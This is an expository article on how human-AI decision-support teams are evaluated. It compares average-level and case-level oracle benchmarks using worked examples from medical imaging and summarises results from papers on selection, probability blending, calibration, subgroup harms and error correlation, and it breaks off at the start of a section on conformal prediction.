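# Case-level and average-level evaluation of AI decision support in medicine, courts, public administration and safety monitoring

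## Two ways to judge a decision-support system

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use such systems when they read scans, and judges, benefits officers and engineers who monitor hazardous equipment use them too. People who buy or regulate these systems usually want to know whether the person and the software do better together than either would alone. An evaluator can compare the joint result with the result of whichever one does better over all the cases, or with the result of whichever one did better on each case. A system can do better than the first standard but worse than the second.

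Suppose a clinician and an AI system read the same chest scans, and each gives its own probability that a scan shows cancer. These two sources of predictions are the *components*. The clinician then sees the AI system's probability, may revise her own, and enters a final probability, which is the *team output*. Evaluators score all three predictions with a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction was, with zero for a perfect one. A common loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. If the patient has cancer, a clinician who said 0.8 gets a loss of 0.04, and an AI system that said 0.4 gets 0.36. For decisions that are either right or wrong, the loss is 0 or 1 respectively, so the average loss is the error rate.

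Scoring needs a *reference answer*, the label that evaluators treat as the truth, such as a biopsy result or the consensus of a panel of experts. It becomes available only after the decision, if at all. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that measures of this kind therefore summarise how a team did on past cases. A clinician with a scan in front of her cannot use them to determine whether to trust the AI's reading or her own.

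### The best component on average

Write $h_i$ for the clinician's loss on case $i$, $a_i$ for the AI system's and $t_i$ for the team's, with $n$ cases in all. The *average-level benchmark* takes the two averages first and then picks the smaller:

$$B_{\text{avg}} = \min\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\right)$$

The team passes if its average loss is below this number. Ferrario and colleagues give this as the standard definition of *complementarity*, the field's usual word for a team that outperforms both the person and the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls the same thing *synergy* and defines it for right-or-wrong decisions, where the final decision must be right more often than either the AI's answer or the person's.

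A hospital could give all the scans to the clinician or all of them to the AI system, and the benchmark $B_{\text{avg}}$ is the average loss under the better of those two policies. If the team cannot beat it, the hospital would have had more accurate readings from the clinician or the AI system alone.

Some teams of people and AI fail the average-level test even though the AI helps the people. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support, with 8,723 readings in six clinical settings. Its score is one minus the squared loss described above, so higher is better. In all six settings, the assisted clinicians scored higher than the unassisted ones but lower than the model alone. The teams therefore failed the average-level test in every setting, but an evaluator who asked only whether the AI helped the clinicians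 would have counted six successes. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, and their memory of it may have affected the later reading.

The test is also purely relative. Ferrario and colleagues observe that a poor clinician and a poor AI system can pass it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. They add that a single figure for a whole dataset can hide a subgroup of patients for whom the team does worse than the clinician or the AI system alone.

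### The best prediction on each case

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, moves the minimum inside the average. The resulting *case-level benchmark* takes the smaller loss on each case and averages those:

$$B_{\text{case}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(h_i, a_i)$$

This is the score of an *oracle*, an imaginary selector that is given the outcome and so always picks the better prediction. Ferrario calls this score the pointwise-min oracle benchmark.

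The case-level benchmark can never exceed the average-level one. On every case, $\min(h_i, a_i) \le h_i$ and $\min(h_i, a_i) \le a_i$. Averaging over the cases shows that $B_{\text{case}}$ is at most the clinician's average loss and at most the AI system's average loss, so it is at most the smaller of the two, which is $B_{\text{avg}}$. A team that beats the case-level benchmark therefore also beats the average-level one, though the converse does not hold. Any team that fails at the average level, as the assisted clinicians did in all six settings, must also fail at the case level.

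The two benchmarks are equal exactly when one component is at least as good as the other on every case. Suppose the AI system has the lower average. The benchmarks are then equal only if the differences $a_i - \min(h_i, a_i)$ add up to zero. None of these differences can be negative, so each must be zero. If the clinician does better than this AI system on even one scan, the benchmarks differ.

That gap does not depend on the team, because neither formula contains $t_i$. A team's margins against the two benchmarks therefore differ by a fixed amount, which the components alone determine. Ferrario makes the point for squared loss, where it means that the best way of combining the predictions is the same under both standards, but the subtraction works for any loss. If a hospital tries two interfaces with the same unaided readings, AI predictions and scans, the interfaces will rank in the same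 order under either benchmark. The choice of benchmark affects only whether they pass and how much room for improvement the evaluator sees.

People disagree about how much weight the oracle deserves. A hospital could adopt the average-level benchmark's policy tomorrow, but nobody can deploy the case-level oracle, because picking the better reading every time requires knowing what the scan shows. Part of the oracle's score is also luck. If an AI system is right on 92% of yes-or-no cases and a coin is added as a second component, the coin will be right on about half of the remaining 8%. An oracle choosing between them is then right on about 96%, although the coin adds no information and the average-level benchmark is unchanged. Ferrario extends the case-level benchmark to any number of people and AI systems, which makes the problem worse, since each extra component can lower the oracle's loss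 and can never raise it. A shortfall against the case-level benchmark shows that a person or AI system had a better answer, but not whether the team could have known whose answer to take, which is usually harder to establish.

### Two cases with opposite verdicts

The benchmarks can disagree on as few as two cases. In Ferrario's first example, each score is the benchmark minus the team's average loss. The team scores +1 on the average-level comparison and −1 on the case-level comparison. The following losses reproduce those values.

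| Loss | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| AI system | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better component on the case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both components have an average error of 2, so the average-level benchmark is 2, and the team beats it by 1 with an average error of 1. But in each case one of the components predicted perfectly, so the case-level benchmark is 0, and the team misses it by 1.

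The score of −1 means that on both scans a perfect reading was available and the team gave a worse one. It doesn't mean that the hospital should break up the team. If a loss of 4 stands for a missed tumour and a loss of 1 for a slightly hedged report, most patients would prefer two hedged reports to an even chance of a missed tumour.

Ferrario's second example keeps the components but changes the team, which now chooses the better prediction on each case. The team's loss is 0 on both cases, so its average-level score rises to +2 and its case-level score to 0. Researchers call this behaviour appropriate reliance, meaning that the clinician follows the AI when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. Ferrario proves that zero is the highest case-level score possible for any *selector*, a way of combining predictions that always returns one of them unchanged, and proves similar limits for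 some other rules. An evaluator who requires a strictly positive case-level score would therefore fail a clinician who made the right choice every time. For workflows in which the clinician simply accepts or rejects the AI's answer, it makes more sense to measure how far the team's score falls below zero.

The same distinction applies when the average is taken over people. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) separates complementarity in a population from complementarity in an individual, using a performance measure where higher is better. Say one stock planner scores 10 alone, another scores 2, and the AI system scores 6. If each planner ends up with the better of their own score and the AI's, they finish on 10 and 6, an average of 8. The planners' average alone and the AI's score are both 6, so the population shows complementarity, with a gain of 2 points, although neither planner has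 done better than the higher of their own score and the AI's. The paper treats this as a selection effect. It can also occur in a hospital that averages over its clinicians. The hospital's gain is real, but it comes from weaker readers adopting the AI's answers and stronger readers keeping their own.

### What an average leaves open about one patient

The name "case-level" can mislead, because $B_{\text{case}}$ is still an average. It takes the better prediction in each case and averages the results across cases. A team can therefore beat it while doing worse than an available prediction on a particular case, if it makes up the difference on others.

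In a different task, the clinician and the AI system each estimate how many millimetres a nodule has grown since the last scan, and the team reports the mean of their two estimates for each patient. For two patients whose nodules have not grown, the clinician's errors are +2 and +1 mm, and the AI's are −2 and +3 mm.

| Error (squared loss) | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
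| Clinician | +2 (4) | +1 (1) | 2.5 |
| AI system | −2 (4) | +3 (9) | 6.5 |
| Team (mean) | 0 (0) | +2 (4) | 2.0 |
| Better component on the case | (4) | (1) | 2.5 |

The clinician is at least as good as the AI system on both patients, so this is one of the special situations in which the two benchmarks are equal, here at 2.5. The team's average loss is 2.0, which is 0.5 lower. The gain comes entirely from the first patient, for whom the clinician's and the AI's errors are in opposite directions and cancel. For the second patient, the AI's estimate pulls the report away from the truth and the team's loss is 4, compared with 1 for the clinician alone, but the comparison with either benchmark doesn't show this harm.

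Ruling this out takes a stricter standard, the *per-case requirement*, under which the team output must in every case be no worse than the best available prediction.

$$t_i \le \min(h_i, a_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

A team that meets the requirement also does at least as well as both benchmarks on average, which follows from averaging the inequality over cases. But no average, however good, implies that the team meets the requirement. Evaluators can check the requirement on past cases once they have the reference answers, but guaranteeing it for the next patient needs different methods.

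The requirement is brittle as a pass-or-fail rule. If the clinician's loss on one scan was 0.04 and the team's was 0.05, the team fails, even if it did very well on the other 9,999 scans. The requirement is mostly useful for finding the cases where the team did worse than one of its members, so that evaluators can count them and see how bad they were. Counting them is easy when each decision is either right or wrong.

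### Right-or-wrong decisions

Suppose a clinician and an AI system each give a yes-or-no answer on 10,000 scans. The clinician is right on 90% of them, the AI system is right on 92%, and both are wrong on 3%. These percentages determine how many scans both get right, how many only the clinician gets right, and how many only the AI system gets right.

| Number of scans | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
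|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 8,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Clinician wrong | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The 500 scans on which the clinician is right and the AI is wrong make up the *correction opportunity*, 5% of the total, because the clinician could correct the AI's mistake. The 700 scans on which the AI is right and the clinician is wrong make up the *override risk*, 7% of the total, because a clinician who overrides the AI there replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An oracle that is right whenever the clinician or the AI is right would be right on 9,700 scans, or 97%.

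The oracle's advantage over the AI system, the better component, is 5 percentage points, which is the smaller of the two shares. This always holds. Let $b$ be the share of cases that both get right, $c$ the correction opportunity and $r$ the override risk. The human is right on $b + c$, the AI on $b + r$ and the oracle on $b + c + r$. Subtracting the better component leaves

$$(b + c + r) - \bigl(b + \max(c, r)\bigr) = \min(c, r).$$

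The oracle can gain almost nothing from a component that is rarely right when the other is wrong, however accurate that component is on its own.

Now suppose the team is right on 94% of the scans. It passes the average-level test by 2 points but makes 600 errors. If the team is never right when both components are wrong, 300 of those errors were unavoidable and the other 300 are on scans that the clinician or the AI system had right. Teams can occasionally be right when both components are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this means contradicting an answer on which the two agree. With more than two options, as Ferrario and colleagues note, the discussion may lead to a diagnosis that neither had proposed. At a fixed accuracy, each such success means one more error on a scan that at least one component had right. If a 94% team got 100 of the scans right that both components had wrong, 400 of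 its 600 errors would be on scans that the clinician or the AI system had right.

It also matters which answers the team gets wrong, and neither benchmark shows this. One team might keep the clinician's right answer on 400 of the 500 correction scans and take the AI's on 500 of the 700 override scans. Another might keep only 200 of the 500 and take all 700. Each is right on 9,400 scans, 2 points above the AI system and 3 below the oracle. But the first team makes 100 errors that the clinician would have avoided by working alone, and the second makes 300. Campagner and colleagues classify all eight combinations of right and wrong for the person, the AI and the final decision. They call it detrimental over-reliance when a clinician who was right follows a wrong AI, and detrimental self-reliance when a clinician who was wrong keeps her answer although the AI is right. The second team's errors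 beyond the unavoidable 300 are all over-reliance. A hospital would want to know this if it had to explain to a patient why a clinician abandoned a correct reading.

None of this can be calculated from the two accuracies alone. If a clinician is right on 90% of scans and an AI system on 92%, the share that both get wrong could be anything from 0 to 8%. At 8%, every AI error is also a clinician's error, so the correction opportunity is zero and the two benchmarks coincide. At 0%, the oracle is always right. If the two erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.8% of scans and the oracle would reach 99.2%. Evaluators therefore need both components' answers for each case.

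Overlapping errors can reduce the gain from combining human and AI answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 952 test items, using a majority vote as the human answer. The humans were right on 49.9% of the items and the AI on 68.9%. Only the humans were right on 8.9%, only the AI on 27.9%, and neither on 22.2%. An oracle that picks the right answer whenever either has it reaches 77.8%. Its gain over the AI is 8.9 points, which is the share that only the humans got right. Independent errors at the same accuracies would have put the gain at about 15.5 points, so the humans and the AI tended to get the same items wrong.

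The paper also tests a hybrid with two thresholds, which was right on 69.3% of items. This technically passes the average-level test, but the margin over the AI alone is about four items in 952, which chance could easily produce, and the hybrid captured less than a twentieth of the oracle's gain. The AI's confidence gave some indication of who was right, averaging 0.65 on the items that only the humans had right and 0.77 on those that only the AI had right. This signal was apparently too weak for the hybrid to use.

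*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger collection of 3,957 items from eight datasets on safety-relevant tasks. Committees of unassisted humans were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items. An oracle that picked the correct answer whenever either had it would reach 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for the AI alone. The methods tested did not consistently achieve that gain, and raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had assistance. Some of the 12.7% may be lucky guesses, as in the coin problem, and we cannot tell these from knowledge using only the table of right and wrong answers.

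### Ferrario's list of workflows

Ferrario recommends the case-level benchmark where errors on single cases matter, such as in medical diagnosis, triage and review, judicial or administrative decision support, and safety-critical monitoring of models. He also recommends it when several AI models predict the same case. He thinks the average-level benchmark may be enough in lower-stakes or large-scale settings, where the realistic alternative is to deploy one fixed component and average performance is the main concern.

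He does not test this assignment. His numerical illustrations use Californian house prices with synthetic human predictions, and simulated pairs of probabilistic predictors. He leaves real human-AI settings to future work. The paper is mainly concerned with proving theorems, and its list should carry only the weight of a reasonable proposal.

It also fits poorly with his own formula. If errors on single cases are what matters, a benchmark that averages over cases is only a partial answer, as the second nodule patient shows. His reason supports the per-case requirement, or a count of the right answers that the team discarded, at least as well as it supports $B_{\text{case}}$. Some of the workflows on his list also fall into both of his categories. Emergency triage, for example, is both high-stakes and large-scale. A health service deciding whether to let software sort all its incoming calls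 needs the average-level comparison, because the alternative it is considering is a single fixed component. When the same service reviews a death in which a nurse read the call correctly but the software led her to change her mind, it needs to know how often that happens.

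## What combining human and AI predictions can achieve

Whether a team can match or beat the case-level benchmark depends on how it combines the predictions and on the type of prediction. Ferrario proves one limit for teams that pick one of the predictions and another for teams that blend probabilities. Both limits hold no matter how good the clinician and the AI system are.

### Picking one of the predictions

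In many workflows the clinician can only accept the AI's answer or keep her own, which makes the team a selector. Ferrario's proof that a selector can match the case-level benchmark but never beat it is short. On scan $i$ the team's prediction is either the clinician's or the AI's, so its loss $t_i$ equals either $h_i$ or $a_i$. In both cases $t_i \ge \min(h_i, a_i)$. Averaging over the scans gives

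$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(h_i, a_i) = B_{\text{case}}.$$

The two sides are equal when the team takes the better prediction, or either one in a tie, on every scan.

The same argument applies to longer chains. If a nurse chooses between her own reading and the AI's, and a consultant then chooses between the nurse's choice and his own reading, the final answer is still one of the three original readings, so its loss cannot be lower than the lowest of their three losses. The proof makes no assumption about the task or the loss, so better training can help a selecting team match this benchmark, but the team can beat it only by producing a prediction that none of its members made.

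### Blending two probabilities

Averaging a clinician's 0.6 with an AI system's 0.8 produces a new prediction, 0.7. Ferrario proves that, under two conditions, this is not enough either for yes-or-no questions. First, the blended probability must lie between the two inputs, as any weighted average does. Second, moving the stated probability of cancer closer to the truth (1 if the patient has cancer, 0 if she does not) must never increase the loss. Squared loss and *log loss* both meet the second condition. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

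Let $q$ be the blend of the inputs $p_h$ and $p_a$. If the patient has cancer, the higher input has the smaller loss, and the blend's loss is at least as large because $q \le \max(p_h, p_a)$. If the patient does not have cancer, the lower input has the smaller loss, and the blend's loss is again at least as large because $q \ge \min(p_h, p_a)$. So $t_i \ge \min(h_i, a_i)$ on every scan, and averaging completes the proof as before. For example, if the clinician predicts 0.6 and the AI predicts 0.8, a blend of 0.7 has a squared loss of 0.09 if there is cancer, against 0.04 for the AI, and 0.49 if there isn't, against 0.36 for the clinician. The result extends to questions with more than two answers under log loss, as long as the blend stays between the inputs for each answer.

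Blending can still beat the average-level benchmark. Suppose two patients both have cancer, and the clinician gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 while the AI gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Both have an average squared loss of 0.25. The blend gives each patient 0.6 and has a loss of 0.16, which is 0.09 below the average-level benchmark but 0.15 above the case-level benchmark of 0.01.

Ferrario concludes that researchers should change how they look for complementarity in classification if the case-level benchmark is right for high-stakes work. But the theorem is at least as strong a reason not to use zero as a pass mark, both for blends of probabilities and for selectors.

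### Numerical estimates

When a person and an AI each give a probability for a yes-or-no question, both err in the same direction, because the truth is 0 or 1 and every probability lies between them. A weighted average of the two therefore cannot be closer to the truth than the better one. With numerical estimates, one can be too high and the other too low, so a weighted average can be closer to the truth than either, as it was for the first nodule patient.

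Ferrario works out the best weight under squared loss. For patient $i$, let $e_i$ be the AI's error and $d_i$ the clinician's estimate minus the AI's. A team that puts weight $\alpha$ on the clinician and $1-\alpha$ on the AI has an error of $e_i + \alpha d_i$. Its total squared loss is

$$\sum_i e_i^2 + 2\alpha \sum_i d_i e_i + \alpha^2 \sum_i d_i^2,$$

which is smallest at

$$\alpha^* = -\frac{\sum_i d_i e_i}{\sum_i d_i^2},$$

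or at the nearer of 0 and 1 if this value falls outside that range. The clinician gets a positive weight only if her disagreements with the AI tend to run against its errors.

For the two nodule patients, the AI's errors were −2 and +3 mm and the clinician's were +2 and +1 mm. The differences $d_i$ are +4 and −2, so the best weight on the clinician is 14/20, or 0.7. With this weight, the team's errors are +0.8 and +1.6 mm and its average loss is 1.6, compared with 2.0 for the simple mean and 2.5 for both benchmarks. The calculation uses the nodules' true growth, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance, so it would have to estimate the weight from earlier patients and would usually gain less.

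A clinician may disagree with the AI in the right direction but not by enough for blending their estimates to beat the case-level benchmark. If the AI overestimates every nodule by 3 mm and the clinician overestimates every nodule by 1 mm, the formula gives the clinician's estimate a weight of 1.5, which is above the maximum of 1. The team's best option is then to use the clinician's estimate alone, which only matches the benchmark. Ferrario finds the same pattern in his simulations with house prices. Blending beats the benchmark only when the synthetic human predictions differ from the AI's in the direction that corrects its errors, and by a large enough amount.

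### Pushing the probability past both inputs

To beat both inputs on a yes-or-no question, the team has to state a probability outside the range between them. Ferrario suggests doing this with log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero at a probability of 0.5. The team averages the two log-odds, multiplies the result by an amplification factor $\lambda \ge 1$ and converts it back to a probability:

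$$q = \sigma\bigl(\lambda\,[\alpha \operatorname{logit}(p_h) + (1-\alpha)\operatorname{logit}(p_a)]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If a clinician predicts a probability of 0.7 and an AI system predicts 0.8, their log-odds are 0.847 and 1.386, and the equally weighted average is 1.117. Without amplification, this average converts to a probability of 0.753, which is between the two predictions. Amplification with $\lambda = 2$ doubles the average to 2.234, which converts to 0.903, higher than both predictions.

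| Log loss | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (0.7) | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| AI system (0.8) | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Amplified output (0.903) | 0.102 | 2.335 |
| Gain over the better input | +0.121 | −1.131 |

One wrong case cancels the gains from about nine right ones, so the rule does as well as the better input only if about 90.3% of the scans with these two readings show cancer.

Whether a combined probability should be more extreme than both inputs depends on how much the two readings have in common. Suppose half of all patients have cancer, and the clinician and the AI rely on evidence that is independent once the diagnosis is fixed. If the clinician gives a probability of 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3) and the AI gives 0.8 (4 to 1), multiplying the odds gives 28 to 3, so the amplified output of 0.903 is exactly right. If both are reacting to the same shadow on the scan, the second reading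 adds little and 0.903 is too high. In Ferrario's simulations, scores tended to improve as the rule moved more cases beyond both inputs in the correct direction, but a few confident mistakes could outweigh many small gains because log loss has no upper limit.

Amplification also does little when the components disagree. With inputs of 0.3 and 0.8 and the same settings, the output is 0.63, which is between them. Amplification multiplies the log-odds, which never moves a probability across 0.5, so a hospital that treats every patient above 50% would treat the same patients with or without it.

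### Why calibration is not enough

A component is *calibrated* if, among all the cases to which it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ turn out positive. For example, one in five of the scans to which a calibrated clinician gives 0.2 will show cancer. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. They prove that a rule is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the least accurate component only if it in effect always follows the same component. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and trusting the most confident component can therefore each be less accurate than every component, even when all the components are calibrated.

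Their proof method can produce a small example. The table has 34 scans, and each component's answer is yes when its probability is above 0.5.

| Scans | Truth | Clinician | AI system | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cancer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | No cancer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 12 | No cancer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Cancer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | No cancer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 12 | No cancer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

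The clinician's probabilities of cancer are calibrated. She gives 0.6 to five scans, three of which show cancer, 0.2 to fifteen, three of which show cancer, and 0 to fourteen, none of which do. The AI's totals are the same, but it gives 0.6 to a different five scans. If scans are flagged at 0.5 or above, the clinician and the AI each miss three cancers and raise two false alarms, five errors in total. The mean of their probabilities never reaches 0.5, so a team that uses it misses all six cancers.

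In the general proof, Peng and colleagues construct such cases for any rule that sometimes contradicts the clinician and sometimes contradicts the AI. They start with a pair of probabilities on which the rule contradicts the clinician, and build a batch of cases in which this pair appears only where the rule's answer is wrong. They then add cases to restore the calibration of both the clinician and the AI. In each case added to calibrate one, the other is certain of the right answer. The top three rows of the table form a batch of this kind, in which the mean gets three scans wrong, the clinician two and the AI three. In any such batch, the rule does strictly worse than the clinician and no better than the AI. A second batch reverses the roles of the clinician and the AI, so the rule does worse than both across the two batches combined.

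The theorem has an exception for a component that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If a calibrated AI system gives a scan a probability of 0, the scan does not show cancer, whatever the clinician thinks. A hospital could therefore follow the clinician except where the AI gives 0 or 1. In the example, this removes her two false alarms and leaves three errors. A probability of 0.95 does not justify overriding her, because it is an average over all the cases that receive it, and the share with cancer could be much lower among the cases where she disagrees.

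The result changes if there are data on how the components' predictions jointly relate to outcomes. All six scans with one reading of 0.6 and another of 0.2 show cancer. A hospital that had seen enough such pairs could answer yes to them and no to all other scans, with no errors on these 34 scans. Peng and colleagues attribute the success of some methods for combining predictions to two features, learning from such data and independence between the components. They doubt that anyone can guarantee independence between a person and an AI system.

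The theorem is about the worst case, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how often averaging will fail in practice. It also applies only to the accuracy of yes-or-no answers. Under squared loss, as Peng and colleagues note, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst component. This is because the squared error of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squared errors.

### Groups that do not gain

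A team can pass the average-level test while some patients get worse predictions than before. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into groups within which the person and the algorithm each have a constant loss. They assume the team's loss in each group lies between the person's and the algorithm's. In their example, doctors grade disease severity in two equally large groups of patient records.

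| Average loss | Group 1 | Group 2 | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Doctor with algorithm | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The team beats the algorithm by 0.05 overall, but the loss in group 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

The paper's assumption is that the team's loss in each group lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. Under this assumption, whenever the team beats the algorithm on average, at least one group does no better with the team than with the doctor alone. Suppose every group did better with the team. Then the algorithm must do better than the doctor in every group, and the team does no better than the algorithm in any group, so it cannot beat the algorithm on average. The claim in the paper's introduction is stronger, that at least one group does worse than with the doctor alone, but the proof allows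 that group to do equally well.

Donahue and colleagues also derive what the team needs in order to pass. Let $w_i$ be the weight that the team puts on the doctor in group $i$, and let $H$ and $A$ be the average losses of the doctor and the algorithm. When the algorithm has the lower average loss, the team's gain over it is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,\ a_i - h_i) - \bar{w}\,(H - A).$$

The covariance is large when the team relies on the doctor in the groups where the algorithm does badly. In the example, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the covariance is 0.175 and the second term is 0.125, so the gain is 0.05. In another example with the same weights and average losses, the losses differ less between the groups, so the covariance is only 0.1 and the team does worse than the algorithm by 0.025. A team that uses the same weight in every group has a covariance of zero, so it cannot do better than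 the algorithm.

These groups may not match the ones a hospital cares about, such as men and women. Within a broad group, the team may follow the doctor on some patients and the algorithm on others and end up with a lower loss than either, so every broad group can gain. Evaluators have to measure each group's result because they can't tell from the theorem which patients lost.

### How far errors overlap

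Overlapping errors matter more when the person does not know how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who can see how an AI system's predictions relate to her own but does not know how accurate they are. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to forecast hundreds of experiments but can run only a few of them. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be sure of doing better with the AI than alone. This standard is easier to meet than the average-level test, which also requires her to beat the AI.

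If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she needs only to know that the AI's predictions have some minimum positive covariance with the truth. She can then adjust her estimate slightly towards whatever the AI adds to her own view. If the errors may be positively correlated, such an adjustment is guaranteed to help exactly when

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

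Here $\theta$ is the truth and $\phi_H$ is her own signal about it. The largest covariance between the two errors that she considers possible is $\gamma$, and the smallest possible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth is $\delta$. The fraction is the share of the variation in her signal that is noise. If half of it is noise, she can tolerate shared error up to half of $\delta$, and if a tenth is noise, up to a tenth of $\delta$. The best experts can therefore tolerate the least shared error when they use an AI system whose quality they don't know. If she knew the joint distribution, the AI would help whenever it contained any useful information that her own signal lacked, which fits what Peng and colleagues found about joint data.

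Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI language models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, and 0.216 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench figure may be partly due to the type of question, because when the outcome is yes or no, a person's and a model's probabilities both miss in the same direction, and their errors tend to correlate even if they reason differently. Asking the model to argue against the obvious view lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the experiments, the only change of sign in 12 combinations of prompt and task. With that prompt, the combined forecast for the experiments had a squared error about 6% below that of the best forecast from the human signal alone. Later models may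 make different errors.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim an exact threshold of error correlation above which no confidence-based rule for combining two predictors can beat the better one. They state that the threshold is 0.8 when each predictor is 80% accurate, but their formula gives 3.2, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. They describe the formula as exact only near chance accuracy, so it offers little guidance for choosing a clinical system.

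### What the experiments found

The best-known summary of the experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On the average-level test, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations often fell short on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones.

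A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked at whether participants found out if their answers had been right. Most studies gave them little chance to learn this way. Teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains over the better of the human or the AI alone when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. This fits the theorem on calibrated predictions, since people learn through feedback which cases the AI tends to get right and they tend to get wrong. But the studies also differed in other ways, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

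### How much of the oracle's score is luck

Adding a coin to an AI system raised the oracle's score by luck alone. If two people independently guess a fair coin toss, the oracle, which picks the correct guess whenever there is one, is right 75% of the time, because both guesses are wrong on only a quarter of the tosses. No usable rule can be right more than 50% of the time in the long run, so the oracle's whole advantage here is luck.

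The 34 scans are the opposite case. Each component is right on 29 of them, and the oracle is right on all 34. A rule that has learned what each pair of readings means is also right on all 34, so it achieves the oracle's full advantage over either component.

Scoring probabilities reduces the role of luck but does not eliminate it. Two people honestly forecasting a fair coin toss would both give 0.5, so the oracle would gain nothing by choosing between them. But if the AI system gives 0.8 and the clinician gives 0.7 for a set of scans, and cancer is present in 90.3% of them, the best forecast anyone can make from those two readings alone is 0.903. Its average log loss is about 0.318, a real improvement on the AI system's 0.357. This only ties with the oracle, which takes the AI's 0.8 when there is cancer and the clinician's 0.7 when there isn't.

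A fairer comparison is with the best rule that uses only what the team knows when it decides. Write $X$ for the other information on the case, $Y$ for the outcome and $\ell$ for the loss. The benchmark is then

$$B_{\text{info}} = \min_f\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(Y, f(p_h, p_a, X)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $f$ ranges over all rules that turn this information into a prediction. For the coin it is an error rate of 50%. Always following the better component is one of the permitted rules, so $B_{\text{info}}$ is never above the long-run average-level benchmark. If the rule has to be a selector, it is never below the case-level one either. The team's shortfall against the oracle then splits into two parts. The distance from the team to $B_{\text{info}}$ is what it could gain by making better use of what it knows, and the rest is luck or information that the team did not have.

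Byun and Wilder cite work by Guo, Hullman and colleagues that analyzes AI advice in terms of information. One finding is that people fail to benefit from AI predictions even when the predictions contain useful information they lack. A person in that position falls short of $B_{\text{info}}$, and better training or a better interface could help her.

Evaluators can't read $B_{\text{info}}$ directly from a table of results. To estimate it, they have to fit a rule to past cases that have both predictions and a reference answer, then test it on new cases. If they test it on the same cases, a flexible enough rule can reproduce the answers it was fitted to and appear to match or even beat the oracle. If they have few cases or choose too simple a rule, they will underestimate what the team could have achieved.

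The case-level benchmark is much easier to calculate, and it still gives the maximum accuracy for workflows in which the clinician accepts or rejects the AI's answer. In the earlier example with 10,000 scans, the oracle was right 5 percentage points more often than the AI system. Better training, a clearer display or an extra test that helps the clinician choose between the two answers could therefore improve on the AI's accuracy by at most 5 points. If the oracle's advantage were half a point, the hospital would do better to improve the clinician's or the AI's readings than to spend money on helping her choose between them.

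## What can be promised about a single case

Evaluators score a decision after the reference answer is known, but a patient wants some assurance before then. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who judges from a photograph of a skin condition that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis. The patient turns out to have psoriasis. Evaluators count the doctor's judgment as an error, even though melanoma was the most likely diagnosis given the photograph.

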